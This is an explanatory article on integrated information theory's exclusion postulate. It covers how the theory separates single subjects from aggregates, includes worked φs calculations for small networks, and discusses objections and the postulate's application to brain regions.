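# Integrated information theory's exclusion postulate as a test for which systems are single subjects

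## Subjects, aggregates and the exclusion postulate

The exclusion postulate is a rule in integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his colleagues have developed since 2004. It is meant to identify which collections of parts are subjects. A subject is anything that has an experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. An aggregate, such as a heap of sand, is a collection of parts that is not itself a subject.

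A brain is a collection of cells that pass signals to one another, and a computer is a collection of electronic components that do the same. Someone who thinks the computer is a mere aggregate because it is nothing but parts passing signals has to explain why the brain isn't one too. It doesn't help much to reply that the brain is alive, because that doesn't explain why being alive should determine whether a system is a subject.

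One response is to give up the asymmetry. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so a computer that performed the same computations as a conscious brain would be conscious. But if the computation runs on a chip in a machine that is part of a network, it is not obvious whether the subject would be the chip, the machine or the network. *System, Subsystem, Hive*, a 2016 paper on such boundary problems, describes IIT as an attempt to separate systems in their own right from things that are systems only because somebody treats them that way.

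Panpsychists, who grant some experience to very simple things such as electrons, face the same difficulty. Even if every particle in a brain has a tiny experience of its own, those experiences are still not one person's view of a room, just as the thoughts of the passengers on a bus do not add up to a thought that the bus has. Philosophers call this the combination problem. A panpsychist needs some principle for when parts make up a further subject and when they are only a collection. Without one, every table and every pair of strangers has as good a claim to be a subject as a brain does.

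IIT is close enough to panpsychism that it also needs a principle for distinguishing subjects from aggregates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, a single photodiode (a device that registers only light or dark) would be the simplest possible conscious thing if it were not part of a more integrated system.

Integrated information theory initially used integration to distinguish a single subject from an aggregate. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, compared a person with the sensor chip of a digital camera, idealised as a million photodiodes with two states each. The chip as a whole can enter 2^1,000,000 different states, easily enough to assign a different state to every frame of every film. But because the photodiodes do not affect one another, the camera would perform just as well if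 the chip were cut into a million pieces. The chip is therefore an aggregate that an observer treats as one thing. In contrast, cutting apart the elements of the brain that underlie consciousness has disastrous effects, and Tononi took the surgical separation of the two hemispheres to leave two subjects instead of one.

The camera is an easy case because its parts do not interact, whereas a computer's components do. When parts interact, integration comes in degrees, and many overlapping groups have some of it, such as the whole brain, the brain minus one cell, and the brain together with the spinal cord. If every integrated group were a subject, each person would contain a huge number of nearly identical subjects. The exclusion postulate rules out these extra subjects.

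### Axioms about experience, postulates about its substrate

IIT's proponents start from experience and ask what a physical system must be like to account for it, whereas most neuroscientists start from the brain and ask how it could produce experience. The proponents list five axioms, properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience, and match each with a postulate about the physical world. In IIT, existing physically means only having cause-effect power, the ability to be affected and to have effects. A substrate is a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, that one can observe and manipulate. All that matters about it is its transition probability matrix, a table giving the probability of moving from each state to every state. Three on/off units have eight states, so their table has eight rows and eight columns. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*,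 explicitly exclude the units' mass, their charge and the laws that govern them.

The axiom of intrinsicality is that an experience exists for itself. In Tononi and Boly's example, when someone looks around their bedroom, the scene exists for them and not for an onlooker. The matching postulate requires a substrate to have cause-effect power within itself, so the information a camera's picture gives to people who look at it does not count.

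According to the axiom of information, every experience is specific, as when someone sees this bedroom rather than another. In physical terms, the substrate's current state must single out one state of the same units as its cause and one as its effect.

Integration means that an experience is one whole. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) illustrates this with the word "SONO" in the middle of a page, which is a different experience from seeing "SO" on one half-page and "NO" on another separately. The integration postulate requires that a system's units specify their cause and effect together, in a way that does not reduce to what separate groups of them specify, and that influence run both ways. In the paper's example, an employee who types up recordings of board meetings is affected by the board, but he is not part of it if nothing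 he does can affect it.

According to the axiom of composition, an experience has structure. For example, I see a hand, a body and a book, and also that the hand belongs to the body and is lying on the book. The substrate must have a corresponding structure, in which subsets of its units have their own causes and effects, and these causes and effects overlap.

The fifth axiom, exclusion, is the one that bears on how many subjects there are. Every experience has definite content, no less and no more. My view of the bedroom includes both the left and right sides, but not the wall behind my head. Oizumi and colleagues also apply the axiom to the pace and resolution of experience, which flows at a certain speed and contains no distinctions finer than a certain size.

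IIT's proponents infer from this that the substrate must also be definite. It must consist of one specific set of units, and those units must have a definite size and time step (what IIT calls a grain). An experience with a sharp border could hardly correspond to a group of neurons if there were no fact about which neurons belonged to it.

The axiom requires a border but does not specify where it falls. The exclusion postulate sets the border using system integrated information (φs), which measures how much a set of units specifies about its own cause and effect as a whole, beyond what it specifies when cut at its weakest link. Under the postulate, only the set with the highest φs among all overlapping sets is a substrate of consciousness.

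The exclusion axiom does not by itself imply the exclusion postulate. Introspection may well show that my experience has one border, but it cannot show that no other experience, with an equally sharp border, belongs to a set of neurons that largely overlaps with mine, because I would not notice that experience. To rule it out, IIT needs the further principle that what exists is what exists the most, which no one finds through introspection.

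The other steps from axioms to postulates are not deductions either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as inferences to the best explanation and notes that an epiphenomenalist, who holds that conscious states exist but cause nothing, could accept the first axiom and reject its corresponding postulate. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, object that the gap between the axioms and the postulates is unbridged. They also report an argument by the philosopher Tim Bayne that some of the axioms are not self-evident, while others are self-evident but too weak to constrain a theory. IIT's proponents can accept that the postulates are not deduced, since they claim only a good explanation. The doubt about self-evidence is harder for them to dismiss, because the axioms are supposed to be irrefutable.

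### Complexes

A set of units is a complex if it has a higher φs than any set that overlaps it, and according to IIT a complex exists for itself. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, illustrate this with a substrate of three units, A, B and C. In the state they examine, A alone has a φs of 0.06, all three units together have 0.13, and A and B together have 0.17. No set overlapping the pair has a φs that high, so the pair is the complex. The trio is fairly integrated and would look like one system to an engineer, but on this account neither the trio nor A alone has experience. The analysis treats C as part of the pair's surroundings and holds it fixed in its current state.

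To find the complexes in a larger substrate, one finds the set of units with the highest φs, sets those units aside, and repeats the search among the remaining units until none are left. Because a unit is set aside once it belongs to a complex, no two complexes share a unit. IIT's proponents say that the substrate "condenses", and the word fits, since the result is a set of separate complexes, a few large and a great many tiny.

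Tononi and Boly call tiny complexes "ontological dust" and say that they would not be conscious in any meaningful way. They also say that every complex, however small, meets the requirements for an experience. The natural way to reconcile these statements is that the dust has experience, but to a degree too slight to matter, which is roughly what a panpsychist says about electrons.

IIT differs from panpsychism in denying that small subjects combine into larger ones. If two units form a pair with a higher φs than either has alone, and no overlapping set has a higher φs still, the pair is a single subject and its members are no longer subjects. The combination problem therefore doesn't arise in its usual form, because the larger experience contains no smaller ones to add up. But accepting this means accepting that a photodiode can stop being a subject because someone has wired it into a larger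 system. That implication is much more contentious when the parts are people.

The rule also depends on assumptions about matter. A highest value is certain to exist only if the number of candidates is finite, so Tononi and Boly assume that the universe consists of a finite number of smallest units that change state in discrete steps. Albantakis and colleagues note that these assumptions may conflict with current physics, and they list this among the ways IIT could be wrong.

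### Which subject, and how much

φs settles which set of units is a subject. It does not settle how much consciousness that subject has. For that IIT has a second quantity, written with a capital letter, Φ, and it is easy to confuse the two because older papers use the same letters differently.

To calculate Φ, one examines every subset of the complex's units. A subset that irreducibly specifies a cause and an effect within the complex contributes a distinction. Relations exist where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap. The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure, which according to IIT accounts for what the experience is like. Φ is the sum of the irreducibility values of all the distinctions and relations.

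φs depends on a system's weakest link, while Φ is a total over all the distinctions and relations within it, so the two need not rise and fall together. A complex of three on/off units can have at most 7 distinctions and 127 relations. A complex of ten can have up to 1,023 distinctions, and its maximum number of relations is 308 digits long. Two complexes with the same φs can differ greatly in how many of these possible distinctions and relations they have. Albantakis and colleagues describe two three-unit circuits that both have a φs of 2 ibits (the unit of intrinsic information), but Φ is 21.01 in one and 3.64 in the other. Under IIT, both circuits are subjects, but the first has nearly six times as much consciousness.

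Under the exclusion postulate, the choice between overlapping sets depends only on φs, not on which set would have had the richer experience.

### How the rule arrived

The theory originally allowed complexes to overlap. In 2004 Tononi already described complexes as the "subjects" of experience, but he discarded a set of elements only if it lay inside a larger set with a higher value. Suppose a core of five elements has a value of 10, and a group of eight that contains the core has a value of 3. The core stays because the larger group has a lower value, and the larger group stays because no set containing it has a higher value. These two complexes share five elements, and Tononi said explicitly that one element could belong to several complexes.

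In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) extended the theory to systems that change over time and still allowed complexes to overlap. A small complex with high integrated information could sit inside a large one with low integrated information, and they called a complex a main complex if all its subsets had lower values. They also wrote that only a complex properly forms a single entity. This seems hard to reconcile with one neuron belonging to two complexes at once, and later versions of the theory resolved the difficulty by ruling out overlap.

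Version 3.0, which Oizumi and colleagues published in 2014, stated exclusion as both an axiom and a postulate and concluded that an element can belong to only one complex at a time. The group of eight in the example above therefore no longer counts as a complex. Moon and Pae, who traced the changes between versions, attribute the ban on overlap to the new postulate, for which they cite a 2012 article by Tononi and the 2014 paper. Version 4.0, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, kept the ban, reworded the axiom in terms of definiteness and changed the measure used to choose between overlapping sets.

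| Version | What picks out a complex | What measures the amount of consciousness | Can complexes overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2004) | Φ, the effective information between two parts at the weakest link | the same Φ | yes |
| 2.0 (2008) | φ, a similar idea applied to one particular state | the same φ | yes |
| 3.0 (2014) | Φ, the difference that the least damaging cut makes to the whole structure of causes and effects | the same Φ | no |
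| 4.0 (2022–23) | φs | Φ, the sum over all distinctions and relations | no |

Before version 4.0, a single number was used for both purposes, so a claim about "high Φ" means something different in a 2014 paper than in a 2023 paper.

### Things that exist for themselves and things that do not

Most objects that people have names for are not complexes, but tables and human bodies hang together, so calling them aggregates seems inadequate. Tononi and Boly therefore distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic entities. An intrinsic entity is a complex with its cause-effect structure, and it exists for itself. An extrinsic entity is highly integrated, typically more so than most of the sets that overlap it, but at least one overlapping set is more integrated. It exists only for something else, such as a person who sees it or bumps into it. Tononi and Boly think that apples, tables, planets and stars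 are probably extrinsic entities. Their clearest example is the human body, which is tightly integrated inside and plainly marked off from its surroundings.

Proponents of integrated information theory call the line between subjects and aggregates the "great divide of being", and they mean literally that only conscious things genuinely exist. This claim is much stronger than a rule for counting subjects. Someone could use the exclusion postulate to identify subjects and still think that a table is as real as anything else. But the rule is not fully independent of the ontology, because the argument for choosing the set with the highest φs is about what exists the most. A reader who finds the ontology extravagant may therefore want another reason for the rule.

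The division also changes the puzzle about brains and computers. Tononi and Boly place the whole brain among the extrinsic entities, along with the heart and the liver. The 2023 journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also allows that only some regions of the brain form the main complex, even if the brain is integrated throughout and with the body. To that extent IIT's proponents grant the objection, since on their view neither the entire brain nor the entire computer is a subject. They claim that the two differ only in what they contain. Part of the cerebral cortex, they argue, is probably one large complex, and a present-day computer contains nothing comparable.

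## A six-unit network: how the theory finds the maximum

Whether the cortex or a computer contains a large complex depends on the φs of an enormous number of overlapping sets. Nobody can calculate those values for a brain, but one can go through the whole procedure for a handful of on/off units. In such small cases, it is easier to tell which steps come from the axioms and which are conventions that IIT's proponents had to choose.

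### From a table of probabilities to φs

The calculation starts from the transition probability matrix. One fills it in by setting the units to each of their possible joint states in turn and recording how often each state follows. Watching the network run would not be enough, because a unit that drives two others can make them switch on together even if neither affects the other. Albantakis and colleagues also assume that each unit's next state depends on the network's present state and not on what the other units do in the same step, so the probability of a joint next state is the product of the single units' probabilities.

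One then picks a candidate set and treats all other units as background. To work out the set's effects, one holds the background units in their current states. To work out its causes, one considers the states the background units may have had a step earlier, weighted by their probability given the network's current state. This treatment of causes is new in the 2023 journal version. In the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues held the background fixed for both causes and effects. In the example of A, B and C, the revision lowered the φs of A alone to 0.04 and left the pair as the complex.

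The next step is to find the effect that the set's current state selects. Write s for the current state and e for a possible next state. The intrinsic effect information of e is

iie(e) = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Here p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e, and p(e) is the average probability of e over all the states the set could currently be in. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of e above that average. The factor in front, which Albantakis and colleagues call selectivity, lowers the result when s leaves several outcomes open. The state e′ is the possible e with the highest result.

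For a possible previous state c, the intrinsic cause information is

iic(c) = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

Here p(s | c) is the probability that c leads to s, and p(s) is the average of that probability over all previous states. The factor p(c | s) is the probability that the set was in c, given that it is now in s. It comes from Bayes' rule, assuming all previous states were equally likely beforehand. The previous state with the highest value is the selected cause, c′.

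To test whether the set specifies this cause and effect as a whole, one cuts it. A partition divides the set into two or more parts and removes the inputs to each part, its outputs, or both. Removing a connection means replacing its signal with noise, so that the receiving unit responds as if the sending unit were on half the time and off half the time. If q stands for a probability after the cut, the losses are

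φe = p(e′ | s) × log₂ [ p(e′ | s) / q(e′ | s) ]

φc = p(c′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c′) / q(s | c′) ]

with any negative result counted as zero. The value for the set under that cut is the smaller of φe and φc. A set that fixes its own future but bears little trace of its own past therefore gets a low value.

The remaining step is to choose the cut. Taking the one with the smallest loss would favour cuts that split off a single unit, because these affect few connections and so tend to cause little loss, even in a network that divides most naturally into two halves. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each loss by N, the largest loss that the cut could cause in any network of the same size. To get N, one multiplies the number of units in each part by the number of units whose influence on that part the cut removes, then adds up the results. The minimum partition is the cut with the lowest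 ratio of loss to N, and φs is the undivided loss at that cut. If several cuts tie for the lowest ratio, the minimum partition is the one with the largest loss.

### Two units that copy each other

Suppose A and B each copy the other's state at every step, and A is on and B is off. At the next step, A will certainly be off and B on. If all four current states were equally likely, that outcome would have a probability of 1/4, so the effect information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits. The previous state must also have been A off and B on, and the same calculation gives 2 ibits for the cause.

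Now cut B's influence on A. B still copies A, but A is as likely to be on as off. The probability of the selected effect falls from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 ibit. The loss on the cause side is the same. The pair allows three different cuts:

| Influence removed | Probability of the effect after the cut | Loss (ibits) | N | Loss ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
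| A on B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three ratios are equal, so the convention for ties decides the matter, and the pair has a φs of 2 ibits.

The pair's value of 2 ibits fits slightly awkwardly with Tononi and Boly's justification for the minimum partition, that a system cannot be more integrated than it is across its weakest link. Cutting one of the pair's links removes only 1 ibit, so "weakest" has to mean weakest in proportion to what the cut could have removed. Even then, the pair's cuts tie, and a convention gives it 2 ibits instead of 1. That convention could matter when comparing the pair with a larger set whose cuts do not tie.

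One can check this arithmetic against the value Albantakis and colleagues published for a ring of six units, each of which copies the unit before it correctly 98.2% of the time. All six copy correctly with a probability of 0.982⁶, or about 0.897. Cutting one connection reduces the receiving unit's chance of copying correctly from 0.982 to 0.5, so the loss is 0.897 × log₂(0.982 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.873 ibits. If that cut separates one unit from the other five, N is 5 and the ratio is 0.175. If it separates three units from three, N is 9 and the ratio is 0.097. Cutting between the two halves in both directions doubles both the loss and N, so the ratio is still 0.097. When ratios tie, the larger loss counts, so φs is 1.747 ibits, compared with the published 1.74.

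With perfect copying, a ring of six or sixty units would have a φs of 2 ibits, the same as the pair. Albantakis and colleagues remark that adding units to their ring would not change its φs, but by their formulas this is true only if the copying is perfect. If each unit copies correctly 98.2% of the time, a ring of sixty has about 0.66 ibits, because the chance that all sixty copy correctly is about one in three.

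Selectivity lowers the value, so a larger set does not automatically have a higher one. If the copying pair, A and B, gains a third unit that switches on and off at random, no complete outcome has a probability above 1/2. The effect information then falls from 2 ibits to 1, although A and B work as before.

The result is different when influence runs only one way. Suppose B copies A, while A ignores B and keeps its own state, and both are on. Cutting A's influence on B causes a loss of 1 ibit on the effect side and half an ibit on the cause side, where the value is lower because B could have been either on or off a step earlier. But B has no influence on A, so a cut in that direction leaves every probability the same. The loss from that cut is zero, so φs is zero.

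φs is also zero for any larger set in which at least one unit cannot reach another by following the connections. A circuit whose signals only run forward therefore has a φs of zero, even if it behaves exactly like a circuit with loops.

### Six units, four of which form the complex

The copying pair has no larger set around it, so there is nothing to exclude. To illustrate exclusion, Albantakis and colleagues compare five networks, each with six units labeled A to F. In each network, A is on and the others are off. Each unit counts an input as +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, multiplies it by the weight of its connection, and adds up the results. If the sum is x, the unit switches on with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−4x)). The weights into each unit add up to 1, so a unit whose inputs are all on switches on 98.2% of the time.

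Six units have 63 non-empty subsets, and each is a candidate. In the last of the five networks, the whole set has a φs of 0.15, while the subset containing A, B, E and F has 0.27. This subset is the first complex because its φs is higher than that of any of the 59 other sets that share at least one unit with it. Repeating the search among the remaining units, C and D, gives a second complex with a low φs. C and D are only background conditions for the four-unit complex.

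Albantakis and colleagues say that, from the outside, the six units behave as a highly integrated whole, and their internal structure is rich enough for complicated behaviour. They describe the whole as "slightly less irreducible" than the four units, though its value of 0.15 is not much more than half of the four units' 0.27. The size of the gap doesn't affect the result, because even at 0.26 the whole would score lower than the four units and so would not be a subject.

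The other four networks have the same number of units in the same state, and only the wiring differs.

| Wiring | Complexes | Reported values (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| A is a bottleneck between the other units | A with B; C, D, E and F singly | low Φ |
| Three pairs with weak links between them | A with B; C with D; E with F | low Φ |
| One-way ring | all six units | φs 1.74, Φ 7.65 |
| Lattice of units with different connections | all six units | Φ 11,452 |
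| The same lattice, slightly altered | A, B, E and F; C with D | φs 0.27 for the four (0.15 for all six) |

In the bottleneck network, many different states of the whole could have led to the current one or could follow from it, so large sets have poor selectivity and small sets score higher. In the network of three pairs, the weak links between the pairs are obvious places to cut. The lattice has neither weakness, and all six units form one complex. Its cause-effect structure contains 27 of the 63 possible distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. A slight change to the lattice can exclude C and D from the subject.

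The second complex in the altered lattice, C and D, may be less integrated than the whole network, which contains them and has a φs of 0.15. If the pair's "low" value is below that, C and D still qualify because the whole network has already been excluded by A, B, E and F, which have a higher φs. Having a higher φs than every overlapping set is thus enough to make a set a complex, but it isn't necessary, and Albantakis and colleagues word the condition accordingly. Whether C and D are a subject on their own can therefore depend on how well the other four units are connected. If those four were less integrated, all six units might form a single complex.

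### Why the highest value should decide

Even if all these numbers are right, the exclusion axiom alone does not explain why the higher φs of the four units prevents the six from being a subject as well.

IIT's answer rests on two principles about existence. The principle of minimal existence is that nothing exists more than the least it exists. This is fairly intuitive, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The principle is the reason for judging a system by its minimum partition and for taking the smaller of the cause and effect values. The principle of maximal existence is that what exists is what exists the most. It is the basis for selecting the cause and effect states, the set of units and their grain. According to Tononi and Boly, the two principles determine what exists wherever the definition of existence as cause-effect power leaves several possibilities open.

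Albantakis and colleagues defend the principle of maximal existence by arguing that if a set counts as one entity because it has the highest φs, then an overlapping set with a lower φs does not count. The inference is valid, but an opponent can reject its premise. They could hold that a set counts as one entity because it is irreducible, and every set with a φs above zero is irreducible to some degree. The tenors in a choir may be better coordinated with one another than the whole choir is, but people still accept that the choir exists. IIT's proponents would answer that the choir exists only for its listeners and members, but that answer relies on the principle they are defending.

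Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, examined a related gap in version 3.0 of the theory, which concerns how many causes and effects a single subset of units inside a system can contribute to an experience. Moon finds the step from axiom to postulate easy to follow for information and integration. If experience is informative, for example, it is hard to see how something that produces no information could contribute to it. The step is harder to follow for exclusion, because an experience could apparently still be definite even if a subset specified several irreducible causes and excluded none of them.

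Version 3.0 justified the exclusion postulate with a causal form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should not posit more causes than we need. Moon replies that having as few causes as possible does not mean having only one. The rest of the reasoning in version 3.0 is that the most irreducible cause already accounts for every difference the weaker ones would have made. This explains why that cause should be chosen if only one counts, but not why only one should count.

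The claim that the strongest candidate leaves the others no causal power of their own is even less secure for whole systems. In the altered lattice, some of the six units' causal power depends on connections through C and D. The four-unit complex does not include those connections, so it is hard to see how it could account for everything the six do together.

Moon nevertheless thinks the axiom can support the postulate, and argues that the alternative leads to absurdity. Suppose one subset specifies two irreducible causes, one contributing red to Mary's visual field and the other blue. If both contributions belong to a single experience, red and blue are superposed somewhere in her visual field, which the axiom rules out. Moon argues that the colours could not blend into purple, because in IIT only interactions among several subsets integrate information, and a single subset cannot merge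 its own two contributions. If the contributions belong to two experiences, those experiences share part of their substrate. Moon infers that their contents must then overlap too, as when someone with synaesthesia hears colours.

The argument seems weak in the case of two experiences, which is the case that bears on how many subjects there are. In a crossword, one letter can belong to both an across word and a down word without blurring either. Two experiences might likewise depend on the same neurons while each has clear contents. Moon needs to assume that a shared substrate implies shared content, and the exclusion axiom does not include that assumption.

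So Moon's argument does not remove the need for the principle of maximal existence. The principle limits a network of six units to at most six subjects, instead of as many as 63, but it is hard to see what evidence could confirm it. Albantakis and colleagues predict that the set with the highest φs in the brain will be where clinical and experimental evidence locates consciousness. Confirming this prediction would link the maximum to the experiences that people report. It would not show that overlapping sets with lower values have no experience, because those sets have no separate means of reporting it.

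### When candidates tie

A rule that selects the highest value also needs a way to handle ties, which symmetrical wiring easily produces. In version 3.0, ties caused the most serious problems when they occurred among the possible causes of a single subset. Moon reports a 2017 example by Krohn and Ostwald in which three possible causes tie for the highest value and each leads to a different Φ. The theory then fails to determine how much consciousness the network has or what its experience is like.

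Oizumi and colleagues had proposed choosing the cause that covers the most units, because a larger cause specifies more for the same irreducibility. Krohn and Ostwald preferred the cause that covers the fewest, because it is more parsimonious. In their own example, this rule removed only one of the three candidates. They added another criterion to separate the remaining two and conceded that it would not work in general. Tononi had already accepted in 2012 that in some ties only one candidate is real, but which one is indeterminate.

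Moon proposes discarding all the tied candidates and taking the next unique one. Suppose the current state of A and B has two equally irreducible causes, an earlier state of A and B and an earlier state of C and D, each with a value of 3. If one removes either cause, the other still suffices. Moon argues that neither makes a difference, so neither exists by IIT's own standard.

A third cause with a value of 2 poses a difficulty because it makes even less difference, since either of the stronger causes would suffice without it. It passes the test only if one removes the tied causes before testing it. Moon also leaves open whether noise in real systems would break most ties.

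Version 4.0 has a rule of the same form for whole systems. If overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, the rule excludes them and selects the next best set that is unique. In the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues explain that tied sets fail the exclusion postulate because none of them is definite. Suppose that B has equally strong two-way connections to A and to C, and that the pairs AB and BC each have a φs of 0.5, while all three units together have 0.3 and each unit alone has less. Because the pairs tie, both drop out, and the trio is the complex. If the connections between A and B are then strengthened just enough to raise the pair's φs to 0.501, AB becomes the complex, so a tiny physical change has removed C from the subject.

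Version 4.0 treats ties between cause or effect states of one system differently. It selects the state that gives the higher φs and, if that does not break the tie, the state that gives the higher Φ. Albantakis and colleagues expect that any remaining ties will generally produce cause-effect structures that are identical from the system's own perspective, so an observer's choice between them would make no difference to the experience. This is a reasonable answer for states, but it would not help with AB and BC, because they are different sets of units and the question is which of them has an experience at all.

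### Continuous systems and large ones

All of these examples use units with two states that change in discrete steps. *The phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) criticizes an earlier version of Φ, but the formulas for φs have a similar problem. To calculate p(e), one averages over all the states a set could be in, giving each the same weight. This is straightforward for two units, which have four states between them. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, however, can take any value within a range. Whether its values are "equally likely" depends on the scale, because equal steps in voltage are not equal steps in the square of the voltage. A different scale could give a different φs, and so possibly a different complex.

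IIT avoids this by assuming finitely many units with discrete states, because the averages then always exist. The objection becomes part of the question of whether that assumption fits current physics, a question Albantakis and colleagues raise, citing Barrett and Mediano. They also cite Barrett and Mediano to support the requirement that the mathematics be unique, since an experience is the way it is and should not depend on a theorist's choice of formula.

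To meet this demand, version 4.0 uses a measure called intrinsic difference. It is zero only if a system makes no difference. It rises with added reliable units and falls with added noise, and it applies to a specific state, not an average over states. According to Albantakis and colleagues, no other measure has all three properties. They acknowledge that the formula for causes uses Bayes' rule and so is not strictly an instance of this measure. They also list choices that remain open, including how to treat background units and ties.

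Such choices can change the results. The Φ reported for the six-unit lattice rose from 6,747 ibits in the preprint to 11,452 in the journal version. In a five-unit network, switching one unit off raises Φ in the preprint but lowers it in the journal version. These are changes in the amount of consciousness, and the complexes in all five of the six-unit networks stayed the same. But a three-unit circuit splits into two complexes in the preprint and three in the journal version, which is a more serious instability for a rule about how many subjects there are.

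Nobody can carry out the calculation for large systems. A set of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred units, and one has to cut each subset in every possible way. There are 12,348 ways to divide six units into parts and assign each part a direction, although some of them amount to the same cut. For ten units there are almost 49 million. One would also have to repeat the search at every grain. The calculation starts from the transition probability matrix, and nobody can put a brain into each of its possible states to see what follows. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units.

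The problem does not show that the theory is false, because a quantity can be real even if nobody can compute it. Researchers can also use an exact formula to add up the values of all the relations without listing them, and Albantakis and colleagues describe approximations and bounds for φs and Φ as a main area of current work. An approximation may well be good enough to show that Φ is much higher in one brain than in another. Applying the exclusion postulate takes more precision, because it requires finding which of many overlapping sets has the highest φs, and sets that differ by a single neuron may have almost the same value. Even in the altered lattice, overestimating the φs of the whole by 0.13 would be enough to pick out the wrong subject.

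## The brain: why a collection of cells could be one subject

IIT's proponents accept that a brain is a collection of cells passing signals to one another. They think it can still contain a subject, because in IIT every complex of more than one unit is a collection. According to the theory, a brain contains a subject if some set of its cells has a higher φs than every set overlapping it. Being alive gives cells no advantage over transistors, because the transition probability matrix leaves out what the units are made of.

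To be a subject, such a set must have a higher φs than any overlapping set of neurons and than each single neuron in it, treated as a system of interacting molecules. Cells are tightly integrated, and if the molecules of one neuron had a higher φs than the cortex around it, the cortex could not be a subject that included that neuron. IIT's proponents expect a large set of neurons to have the highest φs. Nobody has computed φs for a brain, so their case rests on anatomy, small models and indirect measurements.

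### Cortex and cerebellum

The cerebellum, which lies beneath the back of the cerebral cortex, has about four times as many neurons as the cortex. Yet widespread damage to the cerebellum does not directly affect consciousness, while widespread damage to the posterior-central cortex can. The posterior-central cortex is the rear and middle part of the cortex, and includes most of the areas for sight, hearing and touch. If consciousness depended on the number of neurons, we would expect damage to the cerebellum to affect it more.

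Tononi and Boly attribute the difference to wiring. The cerebellum consists of small, largely independent zones through which signals run in one direction. One-way circuits have a φs of zero, and independent zones do not form a larger integrated system, so the cerebellum cannot contain a large complex. In the posterior-central cortex, neighbouring neurons form a grid, and the connections between lower and higher sensory areas fan out and converge. Each neuron does a somewhat different job from its neighbours but shares some of their inputs and targets. Any cut through this network severs many working connections.

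As in the six-unit networks, dense wiring is not enough. The units also have to respond selectively, and there must be no easy place to cut. Tononi and Boly think many prefrontal areas, at the front of the brain, fail the second condition because their local wiring appears to be modular, with "fault lines" between the modules. Adding these areas to the posterior lattice would lower φs, so IIT's proponents leave them out of the main complex, although they have at least as many connections.

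The prefrontal areas are a better test of the exclusion postulate than the cerebellum. A theory in which every integrated set has experience could explain the cerebellum equally well. But it would also imply that the cortex as a whole, which Tononi and Boly describe as highly integrated, has experience.

They also exclude the long loops that leave the cortex, pass through the cerebellum or the basal ganglia (clusters of cells deep in the brain) and return. Under the formulas for φs, cutting one connection can at most halve the probability that the receiving unit enters the selected state, a loss of no more than 1 ibit. Detaching a loop that joins the lattice at only a few points therefore causes a small loss. The loop can still strongly influence what someone experiences, but as a background condition, like the blood supply and the arousal systems that keep the cortex working.

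This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the anatomical claims harder to test. If damage to a region abolishes experience, the region may have been part of the complex or a background condition that the complex needed, and researchers cannot always determine which from lesions alone.

### Neurons, molecules or lobes

So far we have assumed that the units are neurons. Albantakis and colleagues list brain regions, groups of neurons, single neurons, molecules, atoms and quarks as possible units, and time steps from minutes to microseconds. They apply the exclusion postulate to this choice too, so the correct units and time step are the ones that give the complex its highest φs.

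Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch gave the reason in *Consciousness* (2014). If a mechanism had effects at a fine grain and further effects at a coarse one, we would be counting the same causal power twice. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) applies this to minicolumns, groups of typically 100 to 1,000 neurons in the cortex. If minicolumns are the units of the main complex, atoms, proteins, single neurons and whole regions are not.

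The finest grain need not have the most causal power, even though a neuron does nothing that its molecules do not do. A system of trillions of molecules has an enormous number of possible states, and unless its parts are very selective, its causal power is spread thinly across those states. A neuron may fire in response to a given input regardless of the exact positions of its molecules, so it is a single and fairly predictable unit when described as firing or silent.

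*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to build these larger units, called macro units. Each is defined by its constituents, the number of time steps over which they are observed, and a mapping that assigns each sequence of their states to "on" or "off". Each macro unit is also assigned the background units that may carry its influence, and no two macro units may share them. A macro unit has only two states because extra states would bring in causal power that belongs to the finer grain.

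The mapping need not be an average. Two on/off constituents observed for one step allow 14 different mappings, and observed for two steps they allow 65,534. With so much freedom, one could take two neurons that have nothing to do with each other, declare them to be one unit, and build a complex out of such units. Marshall and colleagues block this with two requirements:

- A unit must have a φs above zero, and it must be higher than that of any system one could build from its own constituents at the same or a finer time step.
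- The units together must give the complex the highest φs that any admissible choice of units would give it.

A unit does not need a higher φs than the larger sets that contain it. If it is part of a complex, it cannot have one, because the complex is a larger set with a higher φs. A neuron can therefore be a genuine unit without being a subject.

One example has four units at the corners of a square, all of them off. A unit switches on with a probability of 0.05 if all four are off. The probability rises by 0.05 if the unit is already on, and by 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is on. Whether two vertical neighbours can count as one unit depends on how much a vertical neighbour adds to the probability.

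| Added by the vertical neighbour | φs of one unit | φs of a vertical pair | Can the pair be a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0 | no |
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.005 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.17 | yes |

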